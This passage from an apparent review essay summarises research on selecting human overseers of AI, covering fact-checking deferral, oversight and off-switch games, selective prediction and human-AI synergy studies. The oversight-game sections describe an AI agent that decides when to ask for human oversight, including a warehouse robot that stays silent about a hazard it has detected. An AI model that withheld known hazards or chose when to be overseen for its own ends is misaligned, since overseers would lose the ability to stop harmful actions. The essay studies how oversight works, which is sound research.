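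The test shows that extra information exists, but not how much it is worth. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure this in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how every signal relates to the outcome. The value of a person's judgement is how much this decision-maker's expected payoff rises when the judgement is added to the AI's output. The same calculation can start from the team's final decisions. If adding the AI's output to those decisions raises the expected payoff, the people on the team haven't made full use of it.

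The two methods can give different results because Alur and colleagues measure what the person adds to the AI's inputs, while Guo and colleagues measure what the person adds to its output. Suppose a radiologist and an AI look at the same X-ray, and the radiologist notices a faint shadow that the AI overlooks. The first method would show no contribution, because the radiologist has no information beyond the image. The second would show that the radiologist's judgement adds value to the AI's verdict. An organisation choosing an overseer for its current AI needs the second method. The first is more useful for deciding whether a better AI with the same inputs could eventually take over the person's part.

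Guo and colleagues' measure assumes the best possible use of a person's judgement, so an actual team may gain much less. Estimating it also takes many cases with known outcomes, preferably ones that the candidate and the AI have each judged separately.

### Dividing the work by the AI's confidence

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured what people added in a real oversight task. When an AI handles the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest, their contribution is simple to calculate:

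gain = share of cases handed over × (people's accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them)

The AI handed over 280 sentences (14.6% of the total) to the raters, whose majority vote was 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI on these. This raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold of 0.62 because it gave some of the best results on this set of sentences, so the gain on new sentences may be slightly smaller. Other thresholds below 0.74 also produced a gain.

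They then tested whether an AI assistant could help people with the sentences the AI found hard. They split a pool of raters into ten groups, with an average of 72 participants each. One group worked without help and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's work. The table compares assisted raters with unassisted ones on the 280 sentences.

| What the raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
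|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict only | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

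Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, the best result for any group. But they also followed the AI when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy was not significantly better than that of unassisted raters. Only raters who saw search results with quoted evidence were significantly more accurate overall than unassisted raters (73.3%, compared with 69.3%). They did better when the AI was right (79.3%, compared with 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5%). One likely reason is that the quotes were still useful when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

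In a larger follow-up with the same kind of help, the majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the team's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again.

With practice, individual raters working without help improved from 75.1% accuracy on all the sentences in the first round to 82.7% in the final round. Yet the combined accuracy of the unassisted raters and the AI rose only from 89.3% to 90.3%, mainly because the AI still decided most of the sentences. By the final round, showing raters the evidence no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than when they worked alone.

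### When the AI can't tell which cases to hand over

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* took a similar approach to nine sets of questions, from long reading passages to conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. More than 420 members of the public and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered them. On the 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. The best way of dividing the questions between the people and the AI reached 69.3%. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small, so the true gain could easily be zero.

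The gain was small partly because the people were less accurate than the AI even where the AI was least confident. On 122 such questions, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and the people 28.4%. Handing all of these questions to the people would have lowered the team's accuracy.

The people still knew things that the AI didn't. On nearly one in six of the 122 questions, the people were right and the AI was wrong, and someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 53.3%. But the AI's confidence didn't show which questions those were. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. People and the AI also noticed different things on these tasks. In one, people were better at spotting social manipulation, and the AI was better at spotting technical threats.

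The researchers tried two kinds of help on the low-confidence questions. The first, showing people the AI's two most likely answers with explanations, raised their accuracy to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right, but by only a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had got wrong. Most of the gain therefore came from people copying correct answers that the team already had from the AI.

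In the second, the AI broke each question into smaller ones and passed the hardest to people. This added 25 points on the reading passages, where the parts could be answered separately, but it got every deception question wrong. For example, given a conversation about gardening, the AI would ask the person about the gardening advice but not whether the speaker was being deceptive, even though the person may have had the right information.

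These results come from members of the public and a single AI model. Specialists might have added more, especially on the science questions, where the people's majority vote was right only 44.3% of the time.

### The most accurate AI isn't always the best partner either

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) had already made the same argument about choosing the AI, in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* They modelled a person who accepts an AI's recommendation when the AI is confident enough and otherwise solves the problem alone, which takes time or effort. In this model, the AI's accuracy matters only on the recommendations the person accepts.

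Suppose a correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The person can solve any problem correctly but loses half a point for the effort, so they should accept any recommendation with a confidence of at least 75%. Out of 100 problems, one AI is certain about 40 and gets them all right. It is 70% confident about the other 60 and gets 42 right, for an accuracy of 82%. The person solves those 60, and the team earns 40 + 60 × 0.5 = 70 points. A second AI is certain about 60 problems and gets them all right. It guesses on the other 40 and gets 20 right, for an accuracy of 80%. The person solves those 40, and the team earns 60 + 40 × 0.5 = 80 points, more than with the more accurate AI.

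Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected payoff instead of their own accuracy. On an artificial dataset built to illustrate the problem, a linear classifier became 16.5 points less accurate, while the team's actual payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654 per decision. On four real datasets about credit, reoffending and hospital deaths, expected payoffs mostly rose, but actual payoffs fell. For hospital deaths, the team's payoff with the linear classifier fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The study simulated the person with a formula that used the AI's exact reliability, so it shows that a less accurate AI can make a team perform better, but not how often this happens.

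### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some people who can't answer a question can still contribute useful information. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (ICLR 2026) considers tasks that span several specialities, so no single expert can judge the whole answer. A cardiologist may not know what illness a patient has but still be able to say that it isn't heart disease. Researchers call this a complementary label, one that names a wrong answer instead of the right one.

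Such a label can help an AI a lot once the AI has narrowed down the options. Suppose an AI gives a patient a 45% chance of heart disease, a 40% chance of pneumonia and a 15% chance of something else. If it diagnoses heart disease in 100 patients like this one, it will get 45 right. A cardiologist who can reliably recognise heart disease, but no other condition, confirms it in those 45 patients and rules it out in the other 55. The AI can then diagnose pneumonia in the 55 and get 40 of them right, which brings the team's total to 85.

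Complementary labels can also measure an AI's accuracy without an answer key. Suppose each question has K options and an expert rules out one of the K − 1 wrong ones at random. An AI with accuracy a is wrong a fraction 1 − a of the time, and it will have picked the option that the expert ruled out in (1 − a)/(K − 1) of all cases. If q is the share of questions on which this happens, then

a = 1 − (K − 1)q

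With four options, an AI that picks a ruled-out answer on 6.7% of questions is about 80% accurate. Complementary labels, which each rule out one answer, give a less precise estimate than ordinary labels, which give the right one. At 80% accuracy, an equally precise estimate takes 3.5 times as many complementary labels with four options and 11 times as many with ten. Complementary labels may still be worthwhile if specialists who can rule out one answer are much easier to find than people who know the right one.

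The random choice matters because asking only one kind of expert can make the AI look more accurate than it is. Cardiologists, for example, will rule out few of its answers if it rarely mistakes other illnesses for heart disease. The organisation therefore has to spread the questions across specialities, including those it finds hard to recruit from.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* also combines a few ordinary labels with many complementary ones, and uses complementary labels to both evaluate and improve an AI system.

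### Judging research proposals

Overseers can rule answers out only when there is a right answer. They increasingly have to judge work for which nobody has one, such as plans for new research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared people and AI models on this kind of judgement.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. That researcher's preference counted as the correct answer.

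Other researchers agreed with the answer an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest ranged from about 41% upwards, which can't be distinguished from guessing on a test this small. Baig and colleagues caution that 92 pairs are too few to say much about which models are better.

The models did poorly partly because they paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals came from the same question. When the researchers hid the question, the models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

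The test favours people in some respects. The correct answers are researchers' preferences, so the test doesn't show whether people are better at predicting which research will succeed. Agreement among researchers was only 53% before the discussions and filtering. The researchers also discussed their judgements with each other, an opportunity the models didn't have. A commenter on a post about *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and suggested that neither side had enough resources to give a considered opinion.

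Baig and colleagues tested people and models separately, but their figures give a rough idea of what each could add to a team. Suppose a researcher who is right 77% of the time works with a model that is right 60% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and they share only their verdicts. When they disagree, the researcher is more likely to be right, so the team should always follow the researcher. The team is then right 77% of the time, which is 17 points better than the model alone but no better than the researcher alone. The model could become useful if it also reported its confidence, since a very confident verdict might then outweigh a hesitant one from the researcher.

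## What should an overseer conclude from being asked?

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI passed raters the sentences it was least confident about. A rater who knew this could infer that a sentence was probably hard before reading it. Whenever an AI chooses which cases to pass to a person, its choice is evidence about those cases, and an overseer who uses that evidence can decide better than one who treats the cases as randomly selected.

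### The oversight game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes a simple interface between a person and an AI agent that has finished training. At each step, the agent can either play, which means carrying out the action it has ready, or ask. At the same time, the person chooses either to trust the agent or to oversee it.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
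| AI asks | The action goes ahead | The person can replace or stop it |

The person can't override an agent that acts without asking, so safety depends on the agent asking at the right moments. If the two share a payoff, the agent can't gain by asking less often in a way that leaves the person worse off. Overman and Bayati proved that this also holds in some games where the payoffs differ, as long as the person gets no separate benefit from the agent's questions.

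In a simulation, an agent learned an efficient route across a grid before lava was put in its way. The simulated overseer could recognise lava but didn't know where the agent was going, so it corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. The agent learned to ask for oversight near the lava and act alone elsewhere, and the overseer learned to oversee only near the lava. The agent then reached its goal without touching the lava. The overseer could never have found the route itself, but its help was good enough because the agent asked at the right moments.

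Both players in this game see the same situation, so the human learns nothing new about it from a request. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), each side has private information. The human knows what the possible outcomes are worth, and the AI knows whether its proposal is sound.

### The robot and the shelf

In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a top shelf with a fast, long reach. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf's bracket is sound or about to give way, but the operator can't see this from the floor.

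| Outcome | Worth to the operator | Chance if sound | Chance if hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster pick, no incident | +500 | 80% | 0% |
| Faster pick, slight misalignment | +200 | 15% | 0% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| Dropped item | −700 | 0% | 20% |
| Toppled stack | −1,000 | 0% | 70% |
| Average worth | | +430 | −840 |

The chance of a hazard is 30%, so from this alone the operator expects the retrieval to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. An operator who ignores what a request implies would let the retrieval go ahead even if the robot asked. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, and the robot expects that asking would change nothing, so it stays silent. Whenever the bracket is bad, the harm happens, even though the robot knew about the hazard and the operator would have wanted to stop the retrieval.

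Now suppose both understand that the robot asks only about hazardous retrievals. A request then raises the chance of a hazard from 30% to 100%, and the operator stops the retrieval. The robot assigns a 50% chance that the operator has the values in the table and a 50% chance that they want the retrieval even if it is hazardous. The expected gain over never asking is 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96. If the operator does have the values in the table, the gain is 0.3 × (840 − 100) = 222.

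Asking is worthwhile if the robot thinks the chance that the operator would want to stop a hazardous retrieval is more than 100/840, or about 12%. This threshold doesn't depend on how rare hazards are, because the robot asks only after finding one. An operator who ignores what a request implies steps in only if the chance of a hazard was above 430/(430 + 840), or about 34%, before the request.

| Chance of a hazard | Expected worth of going ahead | Gain if the operator uses the request | Gain if the operator ignores what it implies |
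|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +303 | 32 | 0 |
| 30% | +49 | 96 | 0 |
| 40% | −78 | 128 | 128 |

A candidate with a less accurate estimate of the hazard can therefore be the better choice of operator. Suppose the true chance of a hazard is 30%, but a pessimistic candidate believes it is 40%, and the robot knows this. The pessimist would stop any retrieval the robot asked about, so the robot would ask about the hazardous ones and the team would gain the full 96. A candidate who correctly estimates 30% but ignores what requests imply would gain the team nothing. If each decided without the robot's help, however, the pessimist would stop every retrieval and earn 0, while the accurate candidate would allow them all and earn 49 on average.

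### Reading requests and silences

The meaning of an AI's silence depends on the overseer as well as the AI. If the operator acts on requests, the robot asks about every hazard, so its silence means that the bracket is sound. If the operator is known to approve everything, the robot never asks, so the chance of a hazard is still 30% when it is silent. This operator would be wrong to take the lack of requests as a sign of safety, because their own habit of approving everything caused it.

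Requests are still useful if the robot makes mistakes. Suppose it asks about 90% of hazardous retrievals and 10% of sound ones. By Bayes' rule, a request raises the chance of a hazard from 30% to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. Silence lowers it to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.63), or about 5%. The operator should stop a retrieval after a request as long as the robot asks about fewer than 75% of sound ones, because the chance of a hazard is then above 34%. But if the robot asked about every retrieval, its requests would carry no information and would cost 100 each.

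The right response also depends on why the AI asks. The fact-checking AI handed over sentences because it was unsure of the answer, so raters had to rely on their own judgement. The warehouse robot asks because it has found a problem, so the operator should stop the retrieval even if everything looks fine from the floor. All this assumes the AI asks to help the team and not for its own purposes.

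### How repeated rounds build understanding

The operator's belief can also change with experience. Tong studies a version in which the same hazard persists from round to round and shows two ways the operator can find out about it.

One way for an operator to learn about the hazard is to watch what happens. In the warehouse, stacks topple or items fall in 90% of hazardous retrievals and never in sound ones, so the first accident confirms the hazard, after 1.1 hazardous retrievals on average. Learning takes longer when outcomes are ambiguous. Suppose a warning appears in the log after 60% of hazardous retrievals and 40% of sound ones. An operator who starts with a 30% belief in the hazard would need 5 hazardous retrievals on average to pass the 34% threshold, and one who starts at 10% would need 20.

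The robot can speed this up by asking about a hazard while the operator is still allowing retrievals. Tong assumes that the operator takes a request into account from the next round. If the operator has the values in the table, the team loses 940 on average in the first round, which is 840 for the harm and 100 for asking. In each later round, it loses only the 100 for asking, because the operator stops the retrieval. If the robot stays silent, the team loses 840 every round. After two rounds, the team has lost 1,040 if the robot asks, compared with 1,680 if it stays silent.

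This works only if the operator already knows that the robot asks only about hazards. A newcomer would have to learn that from past requests and what followed them. The operator sees what follows a request only by letting the retrieval go ahead, so someone who always stops the robot never learns which requests were false alarms.

### Acting as if the decision will matter

In both oversight games, the person chooses whether to oversee before seeing whether the AI asks. The choice has an effect only if the AI asks, so the person should choose as if the AI has asked. Economists apply the same reasoning to auctions and elections. A bidder who wins an auction usually had the highest estimate of the item's value, so careful bidders bid less than their own estimate.

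*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) applies this to voters who want the same thing but know different amounts. In its example, everyone would prefer a new policy to the status quo if the policy is cheap, and the status quo if it is expensive. At least one voter knows which it is. The others know only that there is a 90% chance it is expensive.

Uninformed voters do best to abstain and let the informed voters decide, even if they think the status quo is the better bet. Suppose all but one of the uninformed voters choose the status quo. The remaining one can then change the result only if somebody has voted for the new policy, which only an informed voter would do, and only if the policy is cheap. A vote for the status quo is therefore wrong whenever it changes the result. If the uninformed voters all switched to the new policy, each of them would have reason to switch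 back. With one informed voter and two uninformed ones, the group is always right if the two abstain, but right only 90% of the time if they both choose the status quo.

An overseer who can overrule a better-informed AI is in a similar position, so candidate B's best choice was to leave the fact-checking AI's high-confidence verdicts alone.

Experiments disagree about how well people manage this reasoning. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009), voters mostly adjusted as the theory predicts, though incompletely and to varying degrees. But *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (Esponda and Vespa, 2012) found that 50% to 80% of subjects, depending on the treatment, failed to vote strategically. Experience and hints did not eliminate the mistake. Subjects mainly had trouble drawing conclusions from hypothetical events, as opposed to actual ones. This suggests that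 an overseer will find it easier to respond well to an actual request than to set a good rule in advance, such as one for which kinds of action to approve automatically.

### When a better-informed person gets fewer questions

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI won't always consult a person more often if the person knows more. The paper builds on the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an AI can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. In the original game, the person knows everything the AI knows, so an AI that shares the person's goal loses nothing by waiting. In the new version, each side can know things the other doesn't.

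The AI can always wait if the person still knows everything it knows, and it never needs to wait if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, extra knowledge can make the AI wait more often or less often. In one example, a person wants to delete some files, and an AI has code for the job. Only the AI can see whether the code is type A or type B, but it can't see whether the person's operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. All six combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. The table shows what running it is worth in each case.

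| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the person knows only the first digit of the version number. The AI then does best to wait every time, and the person approves the code only on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If the person knows the full version number, the AI does best to run code A without waiting and to wait only with code B, which the person refuses on version 1.0 and approves on the others. The average payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 1.33. The AI asks the better-informed person less often, yet the team does better, so how often an AI consults someone is a poor measure of how good an overseer they are.

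That person may also need to understand what a question implies. Garber and colleagues proved that if people ignore this, giving them more information can make the team do worse. Different payoffs for the same game illustrate the problem:

| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −1 |
| 1.1 | +3 | −4 |
| 2.0 | −6 | −1 |

Code B is bad on every version, so the AI discards it and asks only about code A. An overseer who knows only that the version starts with 1 expects the code to be worth +0.25 and approves it. An overseer who knows that the version is 1.1 refuses, because the average of +3 for code A and −4 for code B is −0.5. But the AI would not have asked about code B, so the code must be worth +3.

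| Person | Average payoff without the AI's vetting | Average payoff with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the first digit, ignores what a question implies | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Knows the full version, ignores what a question implies | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Knows the full version, uses what a question implies | 0.33 | 1.00 |

A solo test would rank the two people who know the full version equally, and both above the person who knows only the first digit, even though one of those two halves the team's payoff.

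Garber and colleagues do not establish how often such cases arise in practice. They also assume that the two sides interact only once and that questions carry no penalty, which makes waiting more attractive than it is in Tong's warehouse, where each request carries a penalty of 100.

### How people respond when an AI defers to them

Tong and Garber et al. studied their models mathematically, without human participants. Overman and Bayati also tested theirs on realistic software tasks, but used a language model in place of the human. Experiments on simpler arrangements show that people change their decisions when they know an AI has passed a case to them, though not always for the better.

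Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal, in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. An AI had been too uncertain to decide on any of the images, and the researchers chose a set on which its predictions were right exactly half the time. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they saw only the image, and 61.9% when a message said the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message led people to expect a hard image and concentrate more. Showing the AI's prediction made people less accurate on average. When the prediction was wrong and the message didn't mention that the AI had deferred, they were right only 41.9% of the time.

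These images were much harder than usual. On a broader set of images, individual volunteers had been right 96.1% of the time. The participants also tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. Without seeing its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images it had classified correctly and on 50.5% of those it had misclassified. A candidate's accuracy on ordinary cases may therefore be a poor predictor of their accuracy on the cases an AI refers to them.

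Clinicians seem to have misread a similar message. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) had 259 clinicians decide how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. One group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the AI's wrong predictions and a few of its correct ones.

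| What the clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's mostly wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without an AI. They may have taken the message as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. The diagnoses the AI showed may also have come to mind more easily than the ones it withheld.

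A test of the same clinicians without the AI would not have revealed this problem, which was worse among those who had never used such a tool in their practice. Their share of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher after the message than without an AI, compared with 2 points higher among clinicians who had used one. Jabbour and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because the study was too small to compare subgroups formally. The group with experience of such tools was also older and included more physicians, which could explain some of the difference.

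## Is skill at working with an AI separate from solo skill?

A solo test would not have detected the trouble clinicians had with an AI that deferred to them. If some people are consistently better than others at working with an AI, and solo skill doesn't explain why, an organisation should test for that ability directly. Weidmann and Deming found something similar in human teams, where some people reliably raise their group's results by more than their solo skill predicts. Researchers have since measured people alone and with an AI to see how closely the two abilities are correlated.

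### Estimating two abilities per person

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used data from ChatBench, the multiple-choice experiment on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning that Kong and colleagues also used. They analysed 11,008 answers that 667 people gave to its 396 questions. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine more while chatting with a randomly assigned AI, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Each correct answer earned 10 cents.

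People got different questions, so their raw scores aren't directly comparable. Item response theory, a standard method for scoring exams, solves this by estimating each person's ability and each question's difficulty together. For answers given alone, the model is

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − difficulty)))

where θ is the person's solo ability. This is the curve from the Boltzmann model of a rater's choices, so someone whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of getting it right.

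For answers given with an AI, the model replaces θ with κ, the person's collaborative ability. It also adjusts each question's difficulty, because an AI makes some questions much easier and barely affects others. About five people answered each question alone and about 15 answered it with an AI, so the model can distinguish hard questions from weak participants.

Three answers are too few to estimate one person's ability precisely. Based on the answers alone, someone who got all three right would get an infinite ability estimate. The model therefore assumes that abilities follow a bell curve across the population, which pulls each person's estimate towards the average. Even so, the typical standard error of a person's estimated solo ability was 0.91, larger than the standard deviation between people (0.85).

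Three questions tell us little about one person's ability. Suppose an average person gets 55% of questions right, and someone whose ability is one standard deviation higher gets about 74% right. If each answers three questions, the average person scores at least as well as the abler one 47% of the time. Riedl and Weidmann therefore make claims only about how the two abilities are related across the whole group, not about individuals.

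### How much people gained

Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for ability and difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. In an earlier version of the paper, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) estimated gains of 29 and 23 points.

By these figures, people with GPT-4o did better than either people or GPT-4o alone. But Kong and colleagues, who analysed part of the same data, put the accuracy of GPT-4o alone at 88.4%, slightly above that of the people using it. The two analyses presumably used different samples of the model's answers. People clearly did better with GPT-4o than without it, but they may not have done better than GPT-4o alone.

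Copying the AI's answers doesn't seem to explain all of the gain. Riedl and Weidmann looked separately at questions that the AI got right at most half the time on its own. With the AI, people still improved on these by 0.80 units, enough to raise a 40% chance of a correct answer to 60%. The AI may still have got some of these questions right during the chat, so this doesn't prove that the pair worked out answers neither could have found alone.

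People were also selective about when to follow the AI. Some participants had to give their own answer before consulting it. In 1,395 cases, either the person's first answer was right or the AI could usually solve the question, but not both. For these cases, Riedl and Weidmann added the share of correct first answers that people kept to the share of wrong first answers that they corrected. People scored 1.47, on a scale where someone who always kept their own answer, always switched or tossed a coin would score 1 and someone who always knew which answer to believe would score 2.

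### How closely the two abilities are related

A model that gave each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with an AI, predicted new answers much better than a model with one ability. The two abilities were still correlated, at 0.34. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability according to the model, was 0.15 to 0.54. Among participants who answered six questions alone instead of three, which gives a more precise measure of solo ability, the correlation was 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79).

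If both abilities follow a bell curve and have correlation r, the better solo performer of two random candidates is also the better partner with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If solo ability and ability with the AI have a correlation of 0.34, the better solo candidate of two is also the better partner 61% of the time. At a correlation of 0.64, this rises to 72%. An organisation that chose between two candidates by solo ability would therefore do better than chance, but it would pick the weaker partner 28% to 39% of the time, even if it measured solo ability perfectly.

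The higher correlation is probably closer to the truth, since it rests on better measurements. For people who answered all six questions alone, Riedl and Weidmann estimated solo ability separately from the first three and the last three questions. If solo ability is stable, these estimates should correlate perfectly once the model has allowed for noise, but the correlation was 0.82 (0.61 to 0.98). A correlation of 0.64 between solo and collaborative ability is weaker evidence that they are separate when compared with 0.82 than with a perfect correlation, and the intervals for 0.64 and 0.82 overlap. Among the people who worked alone, the model with two abilities still predicted answers better than the model with one, though by a smaller margin.

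Working with an AI also narrowed the differences in ability between people. The variance fell by 59%, so the standard deviation fell by a little over a third. Some of this happened because the strongest participants already got most questions right and had little room to improve.

A further analysis found that one unit of solo ability added 0.46 units to performance with the AI (0.24 to 0.77), compared with 1 unit to performance alone. For example, if an average person working alone gets a question right 70% of the time, someone with one more unit of solo ability would get it right 86% of the time. If the average person instead needs the AI's help to reach 70%, the abler person would reach 79% with the same help.

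Riedl and Weidmann then isolated the part of collaborative ability that solo ability doesn't predict. An increase of one standard deviation in this skill added 0.65 units, which would raise the 70% to 82%. The skill helped more on questions that the AI usually got right, while solo ability helped about equally whether the AI was good or bad at the question. So good collaborators may be better at getting correct answers from the AI and recognising them, and their advantage doesn't seem to come mainly from making up for its failures.

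### When the AI only gives advice

Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an experiment that Bansal and colleagues had published in 2021. Its 1,621 participants either judged whether reviews of books or beer were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer, its confidence and, for most of them, an explanation before giving their own answer. The AI was a fixed program that they couldn't talk to. The last two columns of the table compare people who had the AI's advice with those who worked alone.

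| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | +6.3 points | −10.9 points |
| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | +11.3 points | −13.2 points |
| Logic questions | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | +24.7 points | −14.2 points |

On average, people with the AI's advice beat both people alone and the AI alone. All of the gain came from questions the AI got right. On each of the 23 questions it got wrong across the three tasks, people did worse with its advice than without it. Teams achieved between 21% and 38% of the gain they would have made by following the AI whenever it was right and otherwise answering as people do alone. The sample of 20 logic questions was too small to show that teams would still beat the AI on other questions of the same kind.

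People differed both in how good their judgement was and in how much they deferred to the AI. In the beer reviews and logic questions, deference varied almost as much as judgement. Ranking candidates by their accuracy with one AI is therefore risky. Suppose candidate A follows the AI closely and is right 95% of the time when the AI is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. Candidate B is more sceptical and scores 88% and 75%. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, A reaches 87.8% and B 85.9%. With an AI that is right 65% of the time, A falls to 79.3% and B to 83.5%. A is the better choice only if the AI is right more than 78% of the time.

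Riedl and Weidmann attribute the difference between the two experiments to conversation, which lets people question the AI and check its reasoning. That may be right, but the experiments also used different tasks, AI systems and participants. A better test would be to give everyone the same AI and randomly choose who can reply to it.

The experiment with fixed advice is closer to much of what overseers do. A rater usually sees a finished output and can't ask the AI about it, and someone approving an action may see only the proposed action and a short explanation. So how well a person works with an AI in a chat may be a poor predictor of how well they catch errors in such work.

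### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what another agent knows, believes and intends. Studies of human teams have found that it predicts how much people contribute, so Riedl and Weidmann tested whether it also predicts how well people work with an AI.

GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, scored each participant's theory of mind from 0 to 5 based on what they wrote to the AI, not on a separate test. People scored higher if they told the AI what they already knew, supplied information it lacked, asked it to explain its reasoning or suggested that it might be wrong. They scored lower if they asked it trivial questions or told it to "answer this question" without including the question. Greetings and thanks also raised the score, as signs of rapport.

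Several other AI models gave similar scores. To check the scores against human judgement, 32 people rated a sample of 120 conversations. Individual raters agreed poorly with one another (0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but their average was much more reliable. The AI's scores agreed moderately with that average (0.42).

The scores predicted performance more strongly with the AI than without it. Without the AI, the association was 0.40 and may have been zero (credible interval −0.16 to 0.99). With the AI, it was 0.65 units stronger (0.02 to 1.26). The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, because its interval nearly reaches zero and includes it under less restrictive starting assumptions (−0.06 to 1.34). The difference was clearer, at 1.53 (0.48 to 2.57), for a narrower score that excluded rapport and was based only on reasoning about what the AI knows and can do.

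GPT-4.1 also rated the AI's answers as more helpful for people with higher scores, but not for people with higher solo ability. The same person tended to get better answers on questions where their messages showed more theory of mind than usual. A fixed trait, such as long experience with chatbots, can't explain this variation between questions.

This doesn't show that thinking about what the AI knows causes better results. The scores come from the messages, and a clear, complete message is likely to get a better answer whatever its writer was thinking. Riedl and Weidmann adjusted for the messages' length, readability and spelling mistakes, how much people rewrote the question, and how many messages they sent, but these measure clarity only roughly. People who care more about getting the answer right might also write more thoughtful messages and check the answers more carefully. A better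 test would ask a random half of participants to consider what the AI knows before writing to it.

An organisation could use a score to select people without knowing why it works, as long as it predicts joint performance well. The score based on a person's messages has a correlation of 0.22 with the part of collaborative ability that solo ability doesn't predict, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that part. Noise in both measurements lowers that figure, but messages alone are still a poor basis for hiring someone.

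### Knowing how good you are

Someone deciding whether to follow an AI's advice has to know how reliable the AI is and how reliable they are. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of this self-knowledge in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. They showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each was over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 participants also saw an AI's estimate. The other 239 always worked alone. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people, but participants heard only that it was better than the average person and worse than the best.

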